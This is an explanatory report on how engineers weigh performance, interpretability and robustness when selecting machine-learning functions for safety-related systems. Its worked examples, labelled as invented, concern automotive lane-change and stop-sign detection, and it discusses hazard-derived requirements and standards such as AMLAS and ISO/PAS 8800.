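# Performance, interpretability and robustness: choosing between machine-learning functions for safety-related use

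## The function, its three properties and what a trade-off means

In machine learning (ML), a training procedure derives the rule that a program follows from a large set of examples. Engineers use ML when they cannot specify the rule themselves, as with recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. An ML-based function is a defined task that a learned model carries out within a larger system, such as detecting that a nearby car is changing lanes so that an automated vehicle can brake in time. Engineers can usually choose between several designs for such a function, and the design with the fewest errors in ordinary tests may be the hardest to understand or the most likely to fail on an altered or unfamiliar input.

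The surrounding system determines what the function receives and what its errors can cause. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, say that safety considerations are meaningful only within the wider system and its operating context. De Candido (2023), in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, places lane-change prediction in a chain of sensing, perception, prediction and planning modules. The perception module turns raw sensor signals into a list of surrounding vehicles with their speeds, positions and distances, tracked over time. The prediction function takes a few seconds of these numbers and outputs the label left lane change, right lane change or lane keeping.

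Many kinds of model can do that job. A decision tree is a branching series of simple tests, such as whether the car's sideways speed exceeds a limit. An additive model computes one contribution from each input and adds them up. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of arithmetic with thousands or millions of fitted numbers. Hybrids combine these kinds of model. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) describes one in which a gate sends each input either to a readable model or to an opaque one, and the engineer can adjust the proportion. A candidate is one complete design under comparison, consisting of the model, its training, and any monitor or fallback around it.

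### Performance

In this report, "performance" means how well a system does its intended task. This is the word's meaning in AI, according to the software-quality site arc42, though in software engineering it usually means speed.

Suppose an engineer tests a lane-change detector on 1,000 short recordings, of which 100 end in a lane change and 900 do not. The detector flags 120 recordings as lane changes, and 80 of those flags are right. That makes 80 true positives, 40 false positives (false alarms), 20 false negatives (missed lane changes) and 860 true negatives. Four measures follow from these counts:

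- Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct: (80 + 860) / 1,000 = 94%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 80 / 120 = 67%.
- Recall is the share of real lane changes that the detector flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which here gives 0.73. It is low whenever either of the two is low.

Accuracy misleads when one class is rare. A program that always outputs "lane keeping" would reach 90% accuracy on the invented test and miss every lane change. De Candido notes that lane changes are much rarer than lane keeping on motorways, and he tunes his detector on the macro-averaged F1 score, the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores. In the invented test, the lane-keeping class has an F1 of 0.97, so the macro average is 0.85. Precision and recall also relate to different harms, since low recall means missed lane changes,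 which can end in a collision, and low precision means false alarms, which can cause needless braking.

What counts as "correct" is partly a choice. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a function that draws a box around a runway in an image. It accepts a box only if the area shared with the true box is at least 0.7 of the area the two cover together; most applications use 0.5. It also discards boxes below a chosen confidence score, and moving that cut-off changes all the counts. Two published F1 scores can therefore differ because of the settings alone.

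A test score also differs from the quantity an engineer cares about. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022) defines the true error of a model h as the probability that h(x) differs from the right label y when the pair (x, y) comes from the underlying data distribution. Nobody knows that distribution, so engineers estimate the error as the share of mistakes on a finite set of held-out examples. One minus this share is the clean accuracy, provided that the test data are unmanipulated and come from the same distribution as the training data. The error in operation can be quite different from this estimate.

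### Interpretability

An interpretable model is one whose workings a competent person can read and follow without a second model to explain them. The field has no agreed formal definition of interpretability. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no all-purpose definition is possible because what helps a reader depends on the domain. In practice, she writes, an interpretable model usually has a constrained form, such as having few terms or an output that may only rise as a particular input rises. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes a general criterion, that a user who starts from the same inputs as the model should arrive at the same results. The paper also shows that checking this directly is intractable, so the criterion is more useful for defining interpretability than for measuring it.

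Some functions are more readable than others. De Candido counts linear models and decision trees as transparent, provided the trees are not extremely deep. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) also counts generalised additive models as transparent, but excludes some other statistical models as too complex. A designer can also combine readable and unreadable parts in one function. De Candido's detector, for example, applies explicit rules to the outputs of neural networks.

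A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. It may be a heat map over an image, a sentence of text, or a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Rudin objects that such an account cannot be perfectly faithful, since a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. Even close agreement between the two models' outputs is little evidence that they work the same way. Her example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both factors correlate with race in the data she discusses, so an explanation model that uses race could match many of the predictions even though the original model does not use race.

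Her argument applies to explanations offered as descriptions of the model. They may still be useful for finding bugs. Mohseni and colleagues observe that designers mainly use interpretability techniques to improve a network's structure and training, and seldom to support a safety assessment. That balance seems about right for post-hoc explanations.

### Robustness

ISO/IEC 25059, as quoted by arc42, defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system maintains its functional correctness "under any circumstances". No real system could meet that literally, so an engineer has to specify the circumstances. In their study of the robustness requirement in the EU's AI Act, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness depends on which aspects of performance one has in mind, and so is not a fixed property of a system.

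Some authors define robustness purely as consistency. Under the definition in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a model that does equally badly on training and test data is still robust. This is coherent but awkward for safety work, because a detector whose accuracy drops from 60% to 59% would be more robust than one that drops from 95% to 85%. Reporting the accuracy that remains under a stated disturbance is safer. There are two main kinds of disturbance.

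An adversarial input is one that somebody deliberately alters, usually within a stated limit, to make the model err. De Candido gives the standard example of a cat picture that a network labels "dog" with high confidence after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers have produced the same effect with time-series data and physical road signs. Robust accuracy is the share of outputs that stay correct under an attack of a stated type and strength.

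An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the inputs in the training data and can occur without an attacker. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) lists sensor noise, image compression, changed lighting, weather and drift over time as ordinary causes. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on data from a different but relevant distribution, such as another country, sensor or season.

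Authors disagree on whether adversarial inputs are OOD. The same 2026 study of assessment tools accepts that an attacker can cause a distribution shift, whereas Dario and colleagues treat adversarial attacks as a source of errors inside the training distribution, because the altered image looks ordinary. For an engineer, the cause of the disturbance is more useful to know. Mohseni and colleagues note that engineering guidelines class natural disturbances as safety hazards and adversarial ones as security hazards, since an adversary searches for the weakness on purpose. Each kind needs its own test, because a good score against fog is no evidence that a function can resist an attacker.

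### Three kinds of distribution shift

Here x stands for the inputs and y for the correct label. Their joint distribution p(x, y) equals p(x) times p(y|x), the probability of a label given the inputs. It also equals p(y) times p(x|y), the probability of the inputs given a label. A shift can change any of these four distributions, and De Candido illustrates each case with motorway driving.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, cars drive faster on average on German motorways than on American highways. A model trained on German data and used in the United States therefore receives speeds that differ from those in its training data, even though a given movement should be interpreted the same way in both countries.

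In a prior probability shift, the frequency of the labels, p(y), changes while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, one dataset may contain a far larger share of lane keeping than another, or may include emergency stops when the other has none.

A concept shift changes the relation between inputs and labels. For example, a car closing in on a slower one is likely to move left to overtake where traffic drives on the right, but usually moves right where traffic drives on the left. De Candido expects this shift to be the hardest for learned models, which is plausible because the rule the model learned is now wrong, not just based on too few examples. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define concept shift more narrowly, with the input distribution p(x) unchanged. Real changes of country tend to mix all three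 kinds of shift.

### Why an input can be inside the operational design domain and still be OOD

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is specified to work. The automotive definition in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) covers environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A model whose training data come from the ODD will not necessarily work throughout it.

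The assumption fails because people describe an ODD in words, as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) observes, while the training distribution is over the pixels or measurements a model receives. An ageing camera changes the pixels without changing the road, the weather or the traffic. De Candido makes the same point using the example of an ODD of daytime motorway driving with clear lane markings. Recordings from two countries can both fit this description but differ in typical speeds and gaps between vehicles.

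Hodge and colleagues distinguish the cases using a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the training data contain only a few images of it. The model may also have failed to learn some signs despite adequate data, because of how the engineers set up its training. Hodge and colleagues call those signs OOD with respect to the model as well, whereas Dario and colleagues call an error on familiar data an in-distribution error. Under either label, "OOD" does not mean "wrong", since a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones.

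Training data can also fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 synthetic training images in a runway dataset against the landing conditions in their ODD and found that only 7,868 (about 64%) fell within it.

### The Pareto front

With several properties to compare, one candidate seldom wins on all of them. The Pareto front narrows the choice without saying which property matters most. It consists of the candidates that no other candidate equals or beats on every property while beating them on at least one. Here are four invented lane-change detectors, with the share of outputs that come from an interpretable model as a crude measure of interpretability:

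| Candidate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Outputs from an interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 88% | 70% | 100% |
| Additive model | 91% | 74% | 100% |
| Neural network | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Hybrid | 94% | 68% | 60% |

The additive model has higher clean and robust accuracy than the decision tree and is equally interpretable, so the tree can be ruled out. The other three functions form the front. Moving from the additive model to the neural network raises clean accuracy by 4 points but lowers robust accuracy by 14 points and loses all of the interpretability. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the hazard and can't be determined from the front.

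### What "trade-off" can mean

In section 6.1 of his dissertation, De Candido makes the general claim behind such tables, which is that choices in the design of an algorithm involve trade-offs, for example between the performance of ML-based functions and their interpretability, or between performance and robustness to adversarial or OOD inputs. He writes that anyone comparing the performance of such functions should take these trade-offs into account. He makes this claim in two sentences, without a derivation. It covers three pairings, of performance with interpretability, with adversarial robustness and with OOD robustness, and whether there is a trade-off could well differ between them.

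The trade-off between performance and interpretability is the most disputed. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives the common view that more accurate families of models are generally less interpretable. Rudin calls it a myth that greater accuracy necessarily means less interpretability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a field split between these two positions. Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful inputs. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks some interpretability is possible there without losing accuracy. Her claim seems to fit lane-change detection from tracked speeds and distances better than pedestrian detection from pixels.

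Some of the quarrel comes from using one word for three situations.

An inherent trade-off follows from the problem itself, so more data or better training would not remove it. Suppose a detector can reach 95% clean accuracy if it uses a car's indicator lamp, but at most 90% if it uses only the other inputs. Suppose also that an attacker can make the lamp appear on or off at will. Any detector with clean accuracy above 90% must depend on the lamp in some cases, and in those cases the attacker can always force an error. Its robust accuracy must then fall below the 90% that the best detector without the lamp would keep.

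A practical trade-off exists with current data and methods, and may disappear later. Rudin complains that researchers now learn deep learning but not interpretable methods, and that standard toolkits offer little support for them. A team in that position may well end up with an interpretable model that is less accurate. That team faces a practical trade-off, even if another team might avoid it with the same data.

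An apparent trade-off is one that comes from an unfair comparison. Rudin gives the example of comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and concluding that interpretable models are less accurate. She also criticises a well-known diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, because it is not based on data and its axes have no units. Real measurements can also show an apparent trade-off if the models were tuned with unequal effort or compared at different confidence cut-offs.

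Measurements on a few candidate models cannot establish an inherent trade-off, because that requires an argument about every possible model. The table shows a 4-point gap between the additive model and the neural network. If a week of work on the additive model's inputs closes the gap without making that model worse in other respects, the trade-off was only apparent, and the network is no longer on the Pareto front. If competent people try for a year and the gap remains, the engineer should treat the trade-off as practical and plan for it.

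## Setting the minimum requirements from the hazard

A minimum requirement is the level of a property below which a team rejects a candidate model, whatever its other merits. It is safer to set these requirements before training any models, because afterwards the team will be tempted to conclude that the function needs whatever the best model offers. In the AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues describe how to derive these requirements from the hazard.

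### From the hazard to a measurable requirement

Safety engineers first list the hazards of the whole system, such as a vehicle that brakes too late for a car cutting in, and work out which wrong outputs of the ML-based function could contribute to each. They also need to know what level of risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues say this can come from the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the judgement of people who know the setting well.

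The engineers then specify which part of the job the function must do, without mentioning any ML technology or metric. In one example from the guidance, a component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the vehicle is 50 metres away. The same requirement could apply to a hand-written program. How much the function must do depends on the rest of the system. A backup that uses no machine learning reduces what is required of the learned model. A human supervisor can too, but the engineers have to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

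The next step is to translate the safety requirements into properties that can be measured on a model. Hawkins and colleagues always call for both performance and robustness requirements. Performance requirements set levels for measures such as accuracy. Robustness requirements cover inputs that resemble the training data but differ from it because of the environment (such as a flooded road) or the system (such as a failing sensor). For the pedestrian component, the performance requirements include detecting a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and placing features within 5 pixels of their true position. The robustness requirements are that the component does this across the expected range of lighting and regardless of the person's pose. Without them, a model could reach 0.93 accuracy on average but fail at dusk.

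An accuracy figure also counts all errors equally. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than reading it as 30 mph, which makes the vehicle slow, but each counts as one misclassification. The guidance therefore ties each requirement to the outputs that the safety assessment has linked to a hazard. It also warns that relying too heavily on a single measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways.

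Experts can review the translated requirements, or the team can test them before it has a model by simulating a component that meets them and observing what happens to the vehicle. The test is probably most informative when the simulated component makes every error the requirements permit. If the simulated vehicle crashes too often, the requirements are too weak.

### An invented example: how many cut-ins may the detector miss?

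All the figures in this example are invented. An automated vehicle on a motorway meets 10 cut-ins an hour, and a lane-change detector should flag each one so that the vehicle can slow down early. Emergency braking, which acts later, catches 99.9% of the cut-ins that the detector misses. The rest are unhandled misses. The safety team tolerates 0.00001 unhandled misses an hour, or one in 100,000 hours of driving.

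Let m be the share of cut-ins that the detector misses. The braking fails on 0.1% of the misses, so the requirement is:

10 × m × 0.001 ≤ 0.00001, which gives m ≤ 0.001.

The detector may miss at most 0.1% of cut-ins, so its recall must be at least 99.9%. A detector with 94% accuracy and 80% recall, like the one in the earlier invented test, would miss 200 times as many as allowed. Without the emergency braking, which provides most of the safety in this design, the limit would be one missed cut-in in a million. Showing that a detector meets even the 0.1% limit requires thousands of recorded cut-ins.

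The calculation assumes that the braking works as well on the cut-ins the detector misses as on cut-ins in general. This independence assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. Heavy spray can blind the sensors that both functions use, and a motorcycle may be hard for both to track. If a share c of the detector's misses have a cause that also makes the braking fail, and the braking works on 99.9% of the rest, then it fails on c + (1 − c) × 0.001 of the misses.

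| Misses with a shared cause (c) | Misses the braking fails to catch | Highest permitted miss rate | Unhandled misses if the detector stays at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 1 in 50,000 hours |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.009% | 1 in 9,100 hours |
| 10% | 10.1% | 0.001% | 1 in 990 hours |
| 100% | 100% | 0.0001% | 1 in 100 hours |

If one miss in a hundred has a shared cause, the requirement becomes eleven times stricter. Tests of the braking on ordinary cut-ins would not reveal this, because the shared causes matter only among the cut-ins that the detector misses.

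Before training, nobody knows which cut-ins those will be. The team has to assume a value for c, write it down, and check it later against each candidate's misses. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to make such assumptions explicit, and they treat the process as iterative. The value can also differ between candidates. A detector that uses the same radar as the braking will probably share more of the braking's failures than one that uses a camera, so it needs a lower miss rate to be equally safe. It is therefore better to set one tolerable rate of unhandled misses for all candidates and derive each detector's miss-rate limit from it.

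The example also treats all cut-ins alike. Suppose only one of the 10 each hour is close enough to cause a collision. By the same calculation, the detector could then miss 1% of the close ones. But close cut-ins leave the least time for emergency braking. If the braking works in only 99% of them, the limit returns to 0.1%, and it now applies only to close cut-ins, which are rarer in any test set.

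The requirements also need a limit on false alarms, because a detector that flags everything would meet any limit on misses. Suppose the detector makes one decision a second and the team tolerates one needless hard braking in 100 hours, or 360,000 decisions. If every false alarm led to braking, no more than about 0.0003% of decisions could be false alarms. A vehicle that brakes only after several alarms in a row could tolerate far more of them, but it would react later.

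### From events on the road to scores on a test set

The hazard concerns events, such as a missed car or sign, while a test set usually consists of single images or short recordings, so the units have to be converted. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through this conversion for a camera that detects stop signs. Hawkins, the lead author of AMLAS, wrote the use case for BSI, the British standards body.

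The derivation starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs the vehicle is expected to pass in that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so the system architect specifies how many frames must contain a detection for the vehicle to respond safely. The vehicle's top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away the sign must be detected. The component must therefore detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false detections and cap the error in each sign's estimated position at 1.2 metres.

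Missing 5% of stop signs would be terrible, but missing a sign in 5% of frames may be fine because the vehicle sees each sign in many frames. These misses may not be independent, though. A sign behind a branch can go undetected in frame after frame, so the extra frames add little protection. The limit on false detections also depends on the rest of the vehicle. If the limit allows a false stop sign in 1% of frames, as seems to be intended, a camera running at 10 frames a second could produce 360 false detections an hour, and the decision module would have to filter out nearly all of them.

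Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a model finds the signs, avoids false detections and places its boxes well. He notes that the team must justify why 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. This looks hard to do, because a gain in one part of a combined score can offset a loss in another, so a model could reach 0.90 with excellent boxes while missing too many signs. He also gives no figure for the permissible misses per 1,000 miles, so nobody can trace the 95% or the 0.90 back to the hazard. A team following his steps would do well to keep the three limits separate and test each one.

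### How often will inputs leave the training distribution?

For unfamiliar inputs without an attacker, Hawkins and colleagues suggest listing how the input can vary within the domain itself, through outside conditions and sensor limits, and through the technology's known failure modes. Hawkins's list for the stop signs has four levels each of rain and fog, four settings for glare, and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These give 1,728 combinations, some of them impossible, and the 0.90 has to hold across the listed ranges. For fog, he adds an easily understood benchmark that the component should spot stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver.

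The next step is to find out how common unfamiliar conditions are. In the invented cut-in example, suppose a detector misses 0.05% of cut-ins in familiar conditions, half the overall limit of 0.1%. If 1% of cut-ins happen in unfamiliar conditions, the detector can miss about 5% of those and stay within the limit. If 5% of cut-ins are unfamiliar, it can miss only about 1% of them. A detector that misses a fifth of unfamiliar cut-ins exceeds the limit in the first case even if it never misses a familiar one.

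Weather records, sales plans by country and the expected ageing of the sensors can help to estimate how often each condition will occur. But an estimate for the whole fleet can mislead. Snow may account for 1% of all driving, but customers in northern Sweden drive in it for months and bear most of the risk. A team can avoid leaving some users with a much less safe vehicle by setting a separate limit for each condition, as Hawkins does, or by excluding the worst conditions from the operational design domain.

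Any list of unfamiliar inputs will be incomplete. A requirement can't set an accuracy for conditions that nobody has thought of, but it can specify how the system should respond to them, using a monitor and a fallback.

### Could anyone gain from an attack, and with what access?

An attacker who finds an input that works will use it again, whereas heavy spray occurs at some rate whether or not the detector copes with it. The requirement for attacks therefore has to specify the attacker, what they can change and by how much, and the robust accuracy that must remain, rather than an average over many inputs as in the calculation above.

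The first thing to establish is a motive. Someone might provoke a collision to claim insurance money, or want to discredit the manufacturer. The second is access, and for a lane-change detector there are several possibilities:

- Another driver can move oddly or attach something to the car that confuses the sensors. This needs no access to the automated vehicle.
- Someone who buys the same vehicle may be able to extract the model and rehearse an attack on it at leisure.
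- Someone inside the vehicle's internal network could change the tracked speeds and positions directly. Such a person may also be able to command the brakes, in which case a more robust detector adds little and the network needs protecting.
- Someone who can tamper with the training data can plant errors before the model exists. Robust accuracy doesn't measure that risk.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, lists adversarial inputs, tampered training data and model theft among the common security concerns. A robust-accuracy requirement addresses only adversarial inputs.

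A usable requirement for the detector might be that a driver who knows the model and can alter the measured sideways speed of their own car by up to 0.2 metres per second must not be able to raise the miss rate on close cut-ins above a stated level. If nobody has both a motive and a realistic means to do this, the team can leave out a minimum robust accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues allow this, since they count a security requirement as a safety requirement only if it affects how safety-critical the output is. The team should still record its reasoning, because access can change, for instance if the manufacturer later publishes the model.

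### Who must read the model, and to do what?

Hawkins and colleagues call interpretability a "soft constraint". It may be crucial to whether people accept a component, but it becomes a safety requirement only when engineers can link it to a safety outcome. They can find that link most easily by asking who will read the model and what those readers will do with what they learn.

An assessor approving the function needs to understand the whole model, because approval covers inputs that nobody has tried yet. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) estimate how much an opaque model limits this assessment. They weighted each method for checking software in ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, by how strongly the standard recommends it. For a function with a specification but an opaque implementation, only 26% of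 the weighted verification methods still apply, because people can't inspect or walk through a model they can't read. For testing methods, the figure is 97%.

For an interpretable function without a specification, about half of the methods in each group apply. Many learned functions have neither a full specification nor a readable model, so they may lose methods for both reasons. The percentages are shares of methods, not of the faults each method would find. Whether people find a model's faults by reading it is a separate, empirical question.

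A developer looking for faults needs less, and a post-hoc explanation may be enough if it suggests a fault that a test can confirm. Salay and Czarnecki propose using such explanations to check that the inputs driving an output are causally related to it. For example, the average brightness of an image is not an acceptable basis for detecting pedestrians, however strongly it correlates with their presence in the training data.

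An accident investigator has to account for one output, which requires a record of the inputs and the exact model version. The team must plan to keep this record whatever kind of model it chooses. The investigator can use it to find the branch of a decision tree that led to the error, but with a neural network can only reproduce the output, not explain it.

An interpretability requirement is more useful if a candidate can fail it, and "The model shall be interpretable" is too vague for that. An invented example for the lane-change detector is that an independent assessor, given two days and the documentation, shall be able to list every condition under which the function outputs "lane keeping" while a neighbouring car moves sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second. A small tree would pass, but a large network almost certainly would not. If no reader has a safety-related task, interpretability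 has no minimum level and is just one of the merits to weigh later.

### What automotive standards ask

The main automotive text on this choice is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 21448 covers functions that cause harm without any malfunction because they don't work well enough. Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers deriving AI safety requirements, and clause 10 covers selecting AI technologies, architecture and development measures. The introduction leaves hazard analysis to the other standards and states that applications are too varied, and the technology too quick to change, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk.

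According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the inputs the specification recommends for clause 9 include the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, the definition of its input space, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. Ansys, an engineering-software company, describes a process in which engineers derive requirements from the vehicle's hazard analysis and also check which properties, such as robustness and explainability, apply.

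As Hawkins restates it, clause 10 mainly requires a justification that the selected technologies can fulfil the AI safety requirements. On that wording, a team whose opaque network meets its requirements needs no extra justification for choosing it over an interpretable alternative. Interpretability therefore counts only if the team has made it a requirement under clause 9.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the more basic objection that, for Level 3 systems, nobody has broken down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. At Level 3 the vehicle drives itself in certain conditions and a person takes over on request. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO now lists as due for revision, assumes that this breakdown already exists. The invented cut-in example also assumed its figure of 0.00001. Getting that number for a real vehicle may well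 be harder than everything that follows from it.

Salay and Czarnecki propose that engineers choose the type of model that "maximizes interpretability relative to the expressiveness required to correctly implement the function", and justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case. Expressiveness is the range of input–output relations that a type of model can represent. The two University of Waterloo researchers suggested the rule as a way to adapt ISO 26262, and it is not binding. It is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on whoever chooses an opaque model. A team that wants a neural network for lane changes would first have to show that an additive model is not expressive enough.

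As written, the rule is hard to apply, because no learned model implements its function perfectly and nobody knows in advance how expressive the model needs to be. The rule becomes usable if "correctly implement" means meeting the minimum requirements. The team then chooses the most interpretable type of model that meets them all. But suppose an additive model misses 0.09% of cut-ins, just inside the limit, and a network misses 0.02%. Under the modified rule, the team would choose the additive model, even though the network misses fewer than a quarter as many. An engineer could reasonably disagree with that choice, and the argument belongs in the safety case.

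### What general frameworks and the law ask

NIST is the most candid about what its framework leaves open. It says that organisations may face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability, and that accuracy and robustness can be in tension. Analyses can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but "they do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". NIST says that decision depends on the values at stake in the context and should be transparent and justifiable. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't give engineers anything to calculate. NIST is revising the framework, which dates from 2023.

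Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither article specifies how much of one property a developer may give up to gain another. The two articles don't apply directly to motor vehicles and aircraft, which already need approval under their own EU laws, but regulators have to take the articles into account when they write later rules for each sector.

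That work is under way in aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists it as an objective in *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, and published a first general proposal in November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) quotes the agency's aim of systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable", which does not rank one property above the other. By September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period had closed and the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

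A 2026 EASA summary lists robustness testing, performance monitoring and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment among the evidence to expect. The agency advises considering the summary's themes together instead of as separate checklists, so an applicant who improves robustness but reduces accuracy should expect to explain both figures.

A specification for all industries, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is also in preparation. BSI says it is needed because existing cross-industry standards for functional safety don't fully cover AI. It builds on a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, the first part will set requirements for using AI within a safety-related function. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems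 — Part 3*, will give examples of application and was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Until the specification is published, teams outside the automotive and aviation industries have less guidance.

Hawkins and colleagues come closer to a procedure than the general frameworks do. They tell engineers to consider trade-offs, including the one between performance and robustness, to discard models that fail a safety requirement, and to choose the remaining model that best meets the conflicting requirements. They describe this as a multi-objective optimisation problem, in which more than one model may lie on the Pareto front. In their example, five models all exceed the minimum accuracy for each of ten classes of object, and each is best at a different class. They leave the choice among the five to the user, and add that the right choice may differ between country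 roads and city streets.

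## Choosing how interpretable the model must be, and what it costs

A team that has a safety-related reason to use an interpretable model must still decide how interpretable it needs to be. People use the term for a decision tree with ten leaves, a set of fifteen curves, and a network that identifies the parts of an image before classifying it. These models differ in what a person can check and in how many errors they make.

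### Where the cost comes from

Training selects one function from a class of functions, such as all decision trees with at most ten leaves. Write R(f) for the true error of a function f, R* for the lowest error that any function of the same inputs could reach, g for the best function in the class, and h for the function that training actually selects. The excess error of the trained model splits into two parts:

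R(h) − R* = [R(g) − R*] + [R(h) − R(g)]

The first bracket is the approximation error. It arises when the class can't express the true relation, and more data doesn't reduce it. The second is the estimation error, which arises because a finite training set isn't enough to identify the best function in the class. R* is rarely zero, because two cars can have the same speeds and positions but only one changes lane.

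If a team restricts a flexible class of functions to its interpretable members, the approximation error stays the same or rises. The estimation error usually falls, because a smaller class contains fewer functions that fit the training data by chance. The net change in error can therefore be a large increase, zero or a decrease. In this invented example, R* is 4%, and the approximation error is 1.5 percentage points for an additive model and 0.2 for a neural network.

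| Training recordings | Estimation error, additive model | Estimation error, network | Total error, additive model | Total error, network | Cost of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.5% | 8.2% | −1.7 points |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0 |
| 200,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.6% | 4.8% | 0.8 points |

Nobody can measure the two parts separately on real data, because R* and g are unknown. But the team can get a hint from a learning curve, by training each model on a quarter, a half and all of its data and plotting the test errors. If the additive model's error has levelled off while the network's is still falling, the accuracy lost by choosing the additive model will probably grow as more recordings arrive. Better inputs might still improve the additive model, but more data won't help it much.

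A plain additive model can't express that sideways speed matters more when a car is close to the lane marking, because it adds the contributions of speed and distance separately. An engineer can divide the distance by the sideways speed to get the time until the car crosses the line, and give the model that time as another input. The model can then represent the combined effect with a single curve that people can still read.

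The number of parameters is a poor guide to a network's estimation error. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) cites theoretical work suggesting that neural networks often don't overfit even with more parameters than training examples. A small dataset therefore favours the simpler model but doesn't guarantee that it will perform better.

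### The Rashomon set

Several quite different models often have nearly the same error. The Rashomon set contains every function in a class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error in that class. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

Rudin argues that the set of models with nearly the best accuracy is often large, and that a large set probably contains at least one model simple enough to interpret. If so, the team only has to find it. Researchers can estimate the chances beforehand from the Rashomon ratio, the size of the set relative to the whole class of models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, calls it "absolutely magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many real datasets.

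Crook and colleagues reply that Rudin hasn't shown that Rashomon sets are typically large, or that large ones contain simple models. They add that a decision tree big enough to make many fine distinctions is no longer readable. Finding a good simple model can also take too long, since even finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly for every dataset. These objections weaken the argument as a general rule, but they don't affect a team that has already found a simple model that works.

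The argument is weakest for images, sound and other raw sensor data. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, and the useful features are combinations of many pixels that people recognise easily but can't write as a formula. Crook and colleagues note that researchers spent decades on hand-made features for images and language without adequate results, until deep networks learned their own features. This is a good reason not to plan a project around finding a simple model, though one may exist. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that decision trees are held back on very large datasets with poorly defined features because each split tests a single input.

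Lane-change detection avoids this problem because its inputs are already meaningful numbers. However, the perception module that produces them is still opaque, so a readable prediction function makes only part of the chain readable.

Two models in the Rashomon set, whether simple or not, may have equal test error but treat rare inputs very differently. Their test scores are then no help in choosing between them, but reading the models can reveal a reason to prefer one.

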